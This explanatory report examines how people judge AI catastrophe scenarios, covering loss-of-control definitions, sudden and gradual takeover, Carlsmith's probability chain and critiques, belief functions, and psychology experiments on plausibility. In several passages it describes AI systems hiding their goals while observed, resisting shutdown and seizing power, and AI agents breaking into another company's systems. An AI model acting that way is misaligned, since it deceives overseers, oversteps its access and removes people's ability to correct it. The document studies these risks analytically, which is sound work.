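# How AI Catastrophe Scenarios Come to Be Judged Plausible or Far-Fetched

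## What a plausibility judgment is and which AI scenarios are judged

An AI catastrophe scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence could cause a disaster for a whole society or the human species. In some scenarios people use powerful AI as a weapon, and in others AI systems escape human control. People have worried about this since the field began. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped found computing, all wrote about it, but the worry reached a mass audience much later. In September 2026, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, Axios covered the matter in a short explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

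Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, report that some experts consider a loss of human control over AI implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention because it would be so severe. The second view is partly about what deserves effort, not only about what could happen, so a person could consider a loss of control implausible and still think its severity merits some attention.

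### Possible, plausible, probable, desirable

A couple is planning an outdoor wedding for a July afternoon in a town with dry summers. Snow is possible, in the sense that it would break no law of physics, but nobody will plan for it. A thunderstorm is plausible because storms have hit the town in July before, people understand how they form, and nothing anyone knows about this July rules one out. A storm is still not probable, since its chance is about one in ten based on the records. The probable weather is hot and dry. The couple desire light cloud and a breeze, but their desire isn't evidence about what the weather will be.

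A scenario is plausible if it is worth taking seriously, given what people know. It has to be more than merely possible, but it doesn't have to be probable.

Now suppose that bride and groom both accept a one in ten chance of a storm. A tent costs £400 to hire. She puts the loss from a soaked reception at £6,000, so her expected loss is a tenth of that, £600, and she wants the tent. He puts the loss at £2,000, which makes his expected loss £200, and he would rather save the money. They disagree about whether the storm deserves their attention even though they agree on its probability. They might also differ over how far to trust the figure, which is more reliable if it rests on a century of records than on five summers. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) argue that in risk assessment generally, a low probability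 that rests on thin knowledge is a poor reason to dismiss an extreme outcome.

Two people may likewise both put the chance of human extinction from AI at 1%, yet one considers that far-fetched while the other multiplies it by the world's population, gets about 80 million expected deaths, and concludes that few problems matter more. The everyday word "risk" hides this difference because it has several meanings. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates four: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Someone who calls the risk from AI small may mean only its probability, while the listener thinks they mean probability multiplied by consequences.

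Professional scenario planners have worked with these distinctions for decades. They use "scenario" to mean a described course of events leading to a future state, offered for thought or planning and not as a prediction. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, drew on the many published definitions to form a shared one, which requires a scenario to be set in the future, to be possible and plausible, and to take the form of a story. It does not require a scenario to be probable. Some planners avoid probabilities because assigning them properly means listing every outcome in advance, which nobody can do for a distant and open future, while others base their method on probabilities. Crawford, reviewing the field, describes three main approaches, which start respectively from what is plausible, what is preferred and what is probable. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability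 in scenario planning*, trace the history of both words and question whether planners must choose between them.

### Two routes to catastrophe

The first route is misuse, in which people deliberately use a very capable AI system to cause harm and the system does what they want. A group or government might use it to design a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack the computers that run power grids and banks. People mostly disagree about how much the AI adds to what a malicious person could already do, and how much practical obstacles, such as getting hold of materials, would still limit that person.

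The second route is loss of control, which has no settled definition. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a broader definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), requiring only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. If an AI agent ignored its instructions for a weekend until engineers managed to shut it down, that would arguably be loss of control under the panel's definition but clearly not under the first. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that much of the literature never explains what being in control consists of. Some of the disagreement over whether loss of control is plausible is therefore about what the term means.

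In the sudden version, a developer trains a very capable system whose goals differ from what anyone intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a system that plans well would tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown. It might behave well under observation until its position was strong enough, and then act faster than people could respond. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for this outcome: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Sceptics deny that all three will hold. Some argue that AI will never have the capabilities, and others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

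The gradual scenario does not require AI to rebel. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up around 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that do not, and income stops flowing to workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that have grown rich from AI can lobby for rules that speed up the process. Nobody decides to hand over power at any step, but people eventually can no longer take it back. Kulveit and colleagues concede that this "might sound implausible", since new technology has usually made people better off, but they reply that earlier machines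 still needed human workers.

In Kasirzadeh's own gradual scenario, by contrast, many smaller harms (disinformation, cyberattacks, economic disruption) weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual accounts share a questionable assumption that technological progress will continue uninterrupted.

Sudden and gradual scenarios rest on different assumptions, so a person may reasonably accept one and reject the other. A sudden takeover depends on one or a few extraordinary systems, while a gradual one could involve unremarkable systems but depends on a long chain of economic and political steps. Researchers also distinguish *active* loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, from *passive* loss of control, in which people delegate more and more until they no longer govern the result.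 This distinction only partly matches the one between sudden and gradual scenarios, since a system could undermine oversight slowly and people could delegate quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both active and passive cases as loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews only systems that seek power, so its conclusions have little bearing on gradual scenarios.

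In this report, a "takeover scenario" is any account in which AI systems gain power that humans cannot take back, whether suddenly or gradually. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Either a takeover or the misuse of AI could lead to an existential catastrophe.

As of December 2026, the leading AI systems perform at or above expert level in much of mathematics and programming, and AI agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. There is not yet a reliable way to keep highly autonomous systems under control.

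### Who judges, and what they have at stake

The specialists who judge AI catastrophe scenarios are researchers at AI companies, academics, and the staff of AI safety organisations. They know the technology best and often have the most at stake in the judgment. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its stock-market debut on November 19, 2026. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led a public statement against the company's risk-taking, and it had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) in the nonprofit's own newsletter. It is hard to tell which way such interests bias specialists' judgments. Talk of danger may advertise a product as powerful, but it may also invite regulation. A safety organisation would lose much of its purpose if the danger were far-fetched, and scholars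 of AI's present-day harms compete with it for funding and press coverage. These interests don't make specialists wrong, but they give outsiders a reason to ask for more than a specialist's word.

Officials have to spend money and write rules before they have conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. Most countries also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves, according to the UN panel, so their officials must largely judge whom to believe.

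Members of the public have their jobs and safety at stake, but most have no say in what the companies build. When the United Nations released the panel's preliminary report in July 2026, its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, warned that AI could displace workers and leave communities dependent on systems built without them in mind. Voters can make a scenario politically urgent or ridiculous, and they mostly judge it from news coverage and by how much they trust the speaker.

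### Numbers, and how people come to give them

Specialists usually express their judgment as a p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios collected several of these estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, between 10% and 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

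People's p(doom) figures are not comparable, because some people mean extinction by "doom" and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Many estimates also come without a date, and it is often unclear whether the speaker is assuming that AI much smarter than humans gets built. Hinton himself says that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Although a p(doom) does not by itself measure the danger, it is still informative about how worried someone is.

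Superforecasters might give better numbers. They are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, such as who will win an election or whether a ceasefire will hold until spring. These questions resolve within months, so a forecaster can answer hundreds of them and compare the answers with what happened. People disagree about whether the skill carries over to an unprecedented event that may be decades away, and no track record exists that could settle the dispute.

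Any such number also depends on elicitation, the procedure for getting a judgment or a probability from someone, including the wording of the question and the format of the answer. Derbyshire and colleagues showed how much a single word can matter. They gave 264 adults with a degree or equivalent qualification diagrams of the causes behind two quantities, monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median UK house price. Each participant saw the current value and then gave a high and a low value for a later date. Some were asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" values and some for "surprising" values.

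For house prices, the average gap between the high and low figures was roughly £66,000 to £85,000 under "probable", depending on how complicated the diagram was. It was £83,000 to £100,000 under "plausible" and £174,000 to £213,000 under "surprising". The modest difference between "plausible" and "probable" was statistically significant for house prices but not for deaths. The participants were online volunteers considering familiar subjects, so the result may not transfer to specialists considering AI. It still suggests some caution about the distinctions above, because a survey respondent who calls an AI takeover implausible may only mean that she finds it unlikely.

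### Why nobody can wait and see

Waiting to see what happens, the usual way to settle a dispute about the future, does not work for AI catastrophe. If a catastrophe happens, the lesson comes too late to use, and perhaps nobody is left to learn it. If none happens, the years without one are only weak evidence about the risk. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe over the next decade at 20% and another at 2%. A decade without catastrophe had an 80% chance by the first estimate and a 98% chance by the second. It therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.2, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

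Smaller events might partly test whether a catastrophe scenario is plausible. One occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's AI panel concluded that three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat that uncertainty as reassuring either. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the break-in was a failure of corporate oversight, for which the tested remedy is legal liability. Both readings can be partly true, and the panel granted that the immediate lesson was neglected cybersecurity. The incident makes it harder to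 claim that AI agents never act this way outside a laboratory, but how far such behaviour would scale up to a catastrophe remains as contested as before.

In the absence of a direct test, there is evidence about the judgments themselves and how people reach them:

- Conceptual analysis can clarify what standards a scenario ought to meet before anyone calls it plausible.
- Psychological experiments can isolate what moves a judgment, such as vivid detail, whether or not the judgment is correct.
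- Surveys give the spread of opinion among researchers or the public, for one wording at one date.
- Structured debates between forecasters and worried specialists can turn up cruxes, meaning questions whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute.
- Text analysis can reveal which arguments each side relies on and whether the sides answer each other.
- The public dispute of September 2026 is a chance to watch people form and contest these judgments under pressure.
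- Official documents record which scenarios governments chose to prepare for, and sometimes the rule they used.
- Nanotechnology provides a trial of vetting, in which specialists test whether an imagined technology is technically possible before other people discuss it.
- Studies of scenario exercises can test whether working through a scenario changes what participants expect or decide.

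## What can make an untestable scenario plausible

When people can't wait to see whether a scenario comes true, they have to argue about what standard it should meet before anyone takes it seriously. Philosophers of technology debated this in the 2000s over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, which enthusiasts predicted would bring immortality and machines that read thoughts. Much of that debate also applies to AI.

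### Plausible inside a plausible world

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, calls an event plausible if it is feasible and would not terribly surprise us. He places plausibility in a series of increasingly demanding terms. A perpetual motion machine is logically possible because the idea contains no contradiction, but the laws of nature forbid it. Time travel, on his account, is physically possible but beyond anything humans could build. A hydrogen economy is technically possible but not feasible while producing hydrogen takes more energy than it gives back. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, as the past shows, but not plausible, because a city that adopted them today would astonish everyone. Probability comes after plausibility in the series, because people estimate it only for things they already take seriously.

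Enormous stakes therefore cannot make a weak scenario plausible. Nordmann's example is the fear that the particle collider near Geneva might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Someone who multiplies probability by consequences could find that fear worth acting on at almost any probability above zero. Nordmann considers the scenario implausible, however bad the outcome would be.

The ladder works for any single world, including the world of a novel. A scenario about the future is harder to judge because we have to decide both how plausible the event is inside the imagined world and how plausible it is that our world will become that one. Nordmann calls this "plausibility squared". If machines could read minds, police might well arrest people before they committed crimes, but a world with such machines is itself implausible. A world in climate catastrophe is quite plausible, but Nordmann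 doubts that its inhabitants would put huge mirrors between the Earth and the Sun.

Takeover scenarios have the same structure. Two people may both call them far-fetched while disagreeing about whether anyone will ever build AI capable enough to take over. One thinks nobody will, while the other expects such AI within a few years but thinks it will do as it is told.

Nordmann knows of no index that would combine the two judgments into one. He also points out that people in the future will have different values and expectations, so nobody today can judge as they will. He advises taking the future out of the claim, either by treating the imagined world as a thought experiment and asking whether anyone should want it, or by restating the claim as an extension of something already under way. He suspects that many claims would not hold up when restated this way. Some claims about AI now do. For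 example, the Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents sometimes break into other people's computers. The claim that they could outmanoeuvre every government on Earth is still about an imagined world.

### When the "if" drops out

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected to a habit of argument he called the "if and then" syndrome. A writer supposes that a technology might exist one day, then treats this possibility as settled and concludes that its consequences demand attention now. For example, it is legitimate to say that if medicine could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But nobody has shown that medicine can do this, so we can't conclude that anyone who doubts such research today is complicit in murder.

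Extrapolation can also lead people to drop the "if" from a scenario. Participants at a workshop on brain-computer interfaces noted that paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a few years later. They reckoned that at that rate, communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. But the patients were spelling out words through intense concentration, and Nordmann saw no trend from this to transmitting thoughts.

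Nordmann thinks the habit does harm because ethical concern is scarce, and people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the technologies in front of them. By contrast, he says, politicians and the public first became convinced that global warming was real and then looked for remedies. He also accuses Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had argued that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann thinks this amounts to taking something seriously merely because nobody can be sure it is impossible.

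Nordmann called the prospect "incredible" in 2007, and less than twenty years later AI systems match experts in much of mathematics and programming. He was right that failing to rule something out is not evidence for it. But his sense of what was credible proved unreliable, and some early thought about human-level AI would have been worthwhile.

Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied to him in 2008 that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, science would advance without ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical projects would be off limits. She thinks the worry about speculation distracts from the real question of how to bring about what is most valuable. She also holds that an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough, as ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies. This is their main disagreement, because Nordmann denies that severity can make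 up for implausibility. But to weigh severity against likelihood, Roache needs at least a rough probability, and plausibility squared makes a trustworthy one hard to get.

*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation on different grounds, arguing that it can bring out values and questions people would otherwise miss. That seems right, but a good novel can do the same, so this benefit doesn't help an official choose which scenarios to plan for. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020) takes a middle position and looks for criteria that separate irrelevant scenarios from useful thought experiments.

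### Plausibility as something to negotiate

Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, thinks the problem Nordmann describes would remain even if people who study the future limited themselves to plausible scenarios. People can come to think a well-founded scenario is inevitable, just as they can with a wild one, and then they stop looking for alternatives.

Urueña writes about anticipatory governance, an approach to new technology that combines foresight, public engagement and work with scientists before designs and markets are fixed. He argues that Nordmann criticizes only prediction, which is one of four ways to use the future. Planners can also choose a future they want and work towards it, or explore several futures to widen their sense of what could happen. The fourth way is to examine existing visions of the future and ask who promotes them, what assumptions they rest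 on and who would gain.

For that last purpose, an implausible scenario can be as informative as a plausible one, because far-fetched scenarios also attract money and attention. A sceptic who considers AI takeover nonsense would still have reason to study the scenario if investors and officials act on it. Urueña wants a wide range of people to scrutinise and negotiate how plausible and desirable a future is, so plausibility is partly a result of the discussion and not simply a requirement for including a scenario in it.

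Von Schomberg (2011), in *On Identifying Plausibility and Deliberative Public Policy*, worries about what happens before that negotiation starts. He was a European Commission official commenting on NanoFutures, an American project that asked people to discuss imagined nanotechnology products. He separates the plausibility of a whole approach to a subject from the predictability of any single statement. Early in a controversy, entire disciplines compete for authority over it, as molecular biologists and ecologists did over genetically modified organisms. Policymakers cannot wait for the scientists to settle the dispute, so they may back one side without noticing, as he thinks governments did when they chose to "wait and see" on climate change. Interest groups then pick the experts who suit them.

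He proposes identifying the plausible approaches before a political camp forms around each one, and having scientists and officials deliberate openly about how good the available knowledge is and where it has gaps. He also wants them to bring out the assumptions that experts make about what the problem is. For example, a device that detects disease before symptoms appear rests on the idea that doctors should find every disease, even one they cannot treat.

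Deliberation suits AI because no single discipline covers all the scenarios. A machine-learning researcher may know a lot about whether a system would deceive its developers but little about whether a state funded by taxes on AI would neglect its citizens. Through deliberation, officials can learn where each expert's competence ends, though even a well-run group can agree on something false.

### Stages and routes

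Another approach is to break a scenario into parts and put a probability on each. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn, and each has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 0.26, so a scenario can be unlikely even when every step in it is likely. The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. It rises to about 0.53 if each step has a probability of 0.9, and falls to about 0.016 if each has a probability of 0.5.

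Alternative routes, by contrast, raise the probability of a catastrophe. If it could come about by any of three independent routes, each with a probability of 0.1, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so the chance of catastrophe is about 0.27. If instead one hidden condition controls all three routes, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance of catastrophe is only 0.1.

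If there are three independent routes, each with six stages at a probability of 0.8, the chance that at least one route is completed is about 0.60. Two people could agree on the probability of every stage and still arrive at 0.26 and 0.60, because one has thought of a single route and the other of three. People also make systematic errors when they judge by intuition how likely several things are to all happen, which is a reason to write the numbers down.

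### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) contains the best-known calculation of this kind for AI. Joe Carlsmith first made the report public in 2021, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. For this calculation, Carlsmith counts such a system as misaligned if it would seek power in ways nobody intended.

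| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
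| The problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third premise, that someone would deploy a dangerous system, may seem odd. Carlsmith explains it by comparing the situation to keeping genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. In the laboratory, the chimpanzees would design vaccines and election strategies in return for food. As their usefulness became clear, someone would give them more influence in the world, and competitors who refused would fall behind.

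The table addresses part of Nordmann's complaint by keeping each "if" visible and attaching a number to it. The first two premises mostly concern whether the imagined world comes about, and the other four concern what happens in it. Multiplying the numbers therefore lets Carlsmith combine two judgments that Nordmann had no way to combine.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his numbers may not deserve much trust. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%. He suspects that visions of the future "of this type" usually turn out wrong, and he notes that he discusses the subject mostly with friends and colleagues, who are far more worried about AI than most people.

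Progress since 2021 has made the first two premises much more likely to be true. If both were certain and the probabilities of the other four stayed the same, the product would be about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether developers can make such systems safe and whether society would correct its mistakes in time.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares objects that splitting a scenario into steps itself lowers the probability people give it. People like to appear reasonably uncertain about each step, so their answers drift towards one half. With *n* steps, the product then drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, or about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares thinks the probabilities of later steps should usually be much higher than people's estimates, because if the first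 few surprising steps of a forecast come true, the forecaster was probably right about something that drives the later steps too.

He also shows that the same trick can make survival look unlikely. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving. Whichever outcome a writer describes as a chain of requirements will tend to look improbable. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related objection that Carlsmith asks what a catastrophe would require, when he might have asked what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

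Carlsmith had anticipated some of this in an appendix to his report, which reduces the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. He replies to Soares that some claims really are conjunctions. Someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should have to multiply probabilities. Lumping the steps together would hide how much has to happen for the prediction to come true. If a common cause links the steps, the writer should make that cause a premise. On the survival argument, Carlsmith thinks humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, but he accepts that damage on the scale of a trillion dollars and total loss of power may go together more closely than his numbers allowed.

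If the conditional probabilities are correct, their product is the same however many premises the argument is divided into, so any bias must come from the person who estimates them. Carlsmith's three-premise version is a weak check for this bias, because he admits he was already used to thinking in six. Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, even though he was on guard against the bias, which is some evidence that it is real.

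But splitting the scenario into stages cannot explain most of their disagreement. Carlsmith gets 5% and Soares gets 77% on the same three premises. Carlsmith gives 35% to the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build, and Soares gives it 95%. They mainly disagree about AI and how people would respond to it, which changing the format of the argument won't settle.

### Belief and plausibility as numbers

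A single percentage also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that probability handles ignorance badly. He borrows two measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics.

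Imagine a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, and one has a star while two are blank. The evidence supports a star on the next roll to degree 1/6, because only one side certainly has one. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have one too. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

Formally, an expert has a total weight of 1 to distribute. She may put some on catastrophe (C) and some on no catastrophe (N), and leave the rest on the set {C, N}, which means that she cannot say which. Write *m*(B) for the weight on a set B. The two measures for any claim A are then:

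- Bel(A), the belief in A, is the sum of *m*(B) over every set B that lies wholly inside A.
- Pl(A), the plausibility of A, is the sum of *m*(B) over every set B that overlaps A. It equals 1 − Bel(not A).

Belief therefore measures the evidence for a claim, and plausibility measures what is left after subtracting the evidence against it.

Suppose an expert assigns 0.05 to catastrophe and 0.60 to no catastrophe, and leaves 0.35 uncommitted. Her belief in catastrophe is 0.05, and its plausibility is 0.05 + 0.35, or 0.40. If she later learned enough to commit the remaining 0.35, belief and plausibility would be equal.

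Turning these weights back into a probability is awkward because the answer depends on the method. Lohn divides the weight on catastrophe by the combined weight on the two definite outcomes, which gives 0.05 / 0.65, or about 0.08. Splitting the uncommitted weight evenly between the outcomes would give 0.225. Lohn's formula also gives strange results when evidence is thin. With 0.05 on catastrophe, nothing against it and 0.95 uncommitted, it gives a probability of 1.

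The measures help show where forecasters disagree. Lohn considers two groups who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and 0.25. On his formula, both groups could have a belief of 0.0005. The first group would put about half its weight on no catastrophe, while the second would leave almost all of its weight uncommitted. They would then agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn doesn't know whether the forecasters meant this, because nobody asked them. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

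#### Combining several experts

Suppose a second expert puts 0.30 on catastrophe and 0.20 on no catastrophe, and leaves 0.50 uncommitted. To combine her view with the first expert's, multiply each weight of one by each weight of the other. Catastrophe receives the products where both experts back it, or where one backs it and the other is uncommitted:

0.05 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.145

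The same method assigns 0.49 to "no catastrophe" and leaves 0.175 uncommitted. The remaining 0.19 is conflict, where one expert assigns weight to "catastrophe" and the other to "no catastrophe".

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.81. Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.18 and plausibility 0.40. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.145 and a plausibility of 0.51. The choice of rule changes the answer only moderately here.

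When experts' judgments are combined, the result depends heavily on what each expert means by the confidence she doesn't assign to catastrophe. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence represents ignorance, Dempster's rule for combining evidence gives a combined belief in catastrophe of 32%. If it represents evidence against catastrophe, the same rule gives 4%.

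Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results when experts conflict sharply, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out decades ago. Suppose one expert assigns 0.99 to no catastrophe and 0.01 to a gradual takeover, while another assigns 0.99 to a sudden takeover and 0.01 to a gradual one. Gradual takeover is the only outcome both allow, so the rule treats it as certain, even though both consider it very unlikely. Yager's rule avoids this by leaving almost all the weight uncommitted, which is more sensible but gives an official very little information.

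Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If ten people read the same alarming report and each put 0.15 on catastrophe, leaving the rest uncommitted, either rule would give a combined belief of 0.80 because it would count the same evidence ten times. This is a serious problem in AI, where specialists read the same papers and often know each other.

Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling when experts share evidence. This method raises each expert's weight to a fractional power and multiplies the results, which gives a kind of average. If ten experts all assign 0.15, the pooled weight stays at 0.15. But if one expert assigns an outcome exactly zero, its pooled weight is zero, however many others disagree. Lohn concedes that the methods can give strange and varied results, and that belief and plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". He values them mainly as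 a clearer way to think and talk about risk.

Plausibility in this formal sense is also much weaker than everyday plausibility. An expert who knows nothing about a scenario, whether an AI takeover or an alien invasion, leaves all her weight uncommitted, so its belief is 0 and its plausibility is 1. Lohn expects that high ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so motivate stronger policy. Nordmann would object that this again treats the lack of a refutation as a reason for concern. An official who hears that a catastrophe has a plausibility of 0.9 should also ask for its belief, because beliefs of 0.3 and 0.001 call for very different responses.

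## Psychological experiments on imagination, detail and messages

Soares and Carlsmith disagreed partly about whether splitting a scenario into steps changes the probability people give it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on a broader version of this question by describing the same event in different ways and comparing people's answers. Most of the experiments below concern elections, illnesses and floods rather than AI, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

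### Imagining an event

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a higher chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups predicted similar season records.

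Earlier studies had found that explaining how an event might come about makes it seem more likely, perhaps because people think up causes for it. Carroll asked some of his students to explain the event as well as imagine it, but explaining it made no further difference. He concluded that people were relying on the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

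Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found the same effect for events in people's own lives. People who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers also visited homeowners and either described cable television or asked them to imagine enjoying it. About 47% of those who imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who heard the description.

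If people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can imagine it, trying to imagine something hard to picture should make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 study) tested this with an invented disease. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the hard-to-picture ones made them think it less likely.

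This might matter for AI because films have made a sudden robot takeover easy to picture, while a gradual loss of influence over firms and governments has no obvious scene to imagine. People may therefore overrate the sudden scenario compared with the gradual one. Nobody has seen an AI takeover of either kind, so how easily people picture one depends mostly on what they have watched and read. Ease of imagining is often a better guide to probability for familiar events, which are easy to picture partly because they are common.

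### Adding a cause

An event can't be less probable than the same event together with a particular cause. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people's estimates often break this rule, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked 245 students, and then 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, to estimate the chance of various events in 1983. Most of the Istanbul participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw only one version of an event. The table gives geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

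| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.47% |
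| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

These numbers are inconsistent, but we can't tell from them which is wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have been swayed by a good story, or the others may have failed to think of an invasion, making 0.14% too low. Someone who learns of a new route to an outcome can reasonably raise their estimate of that outcome. The forecasters as a group still made a mistake, but the cause may have been too little imagination rather than too much.

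Tversky and Kahneman attribute errors of this kind to the link between cause and effect. A diplomatic break would be quite likely if Russia did invade Poland, and they think this high conditional probability raises people's estimates of the chance that both events happen. They tested the idea by asking 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. 58% chose the second answer, which can't be right. When the person over 55 was a different, unrelated man, only 29% made the error.

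Adding a motive can have the same effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability. On average, they ranked "He killed one of his employees" as less probable than "He killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", although he might have killed an employee for many other reasons.

#### Does expertise help?

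Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians short descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. On average across the problems, 91% of physicians judged a typical symptom and an unusual one together to be more probable than the unusual one alone. They had understood the question, since 60 of the 62 asked said they knew a patient could have other symptoms too.

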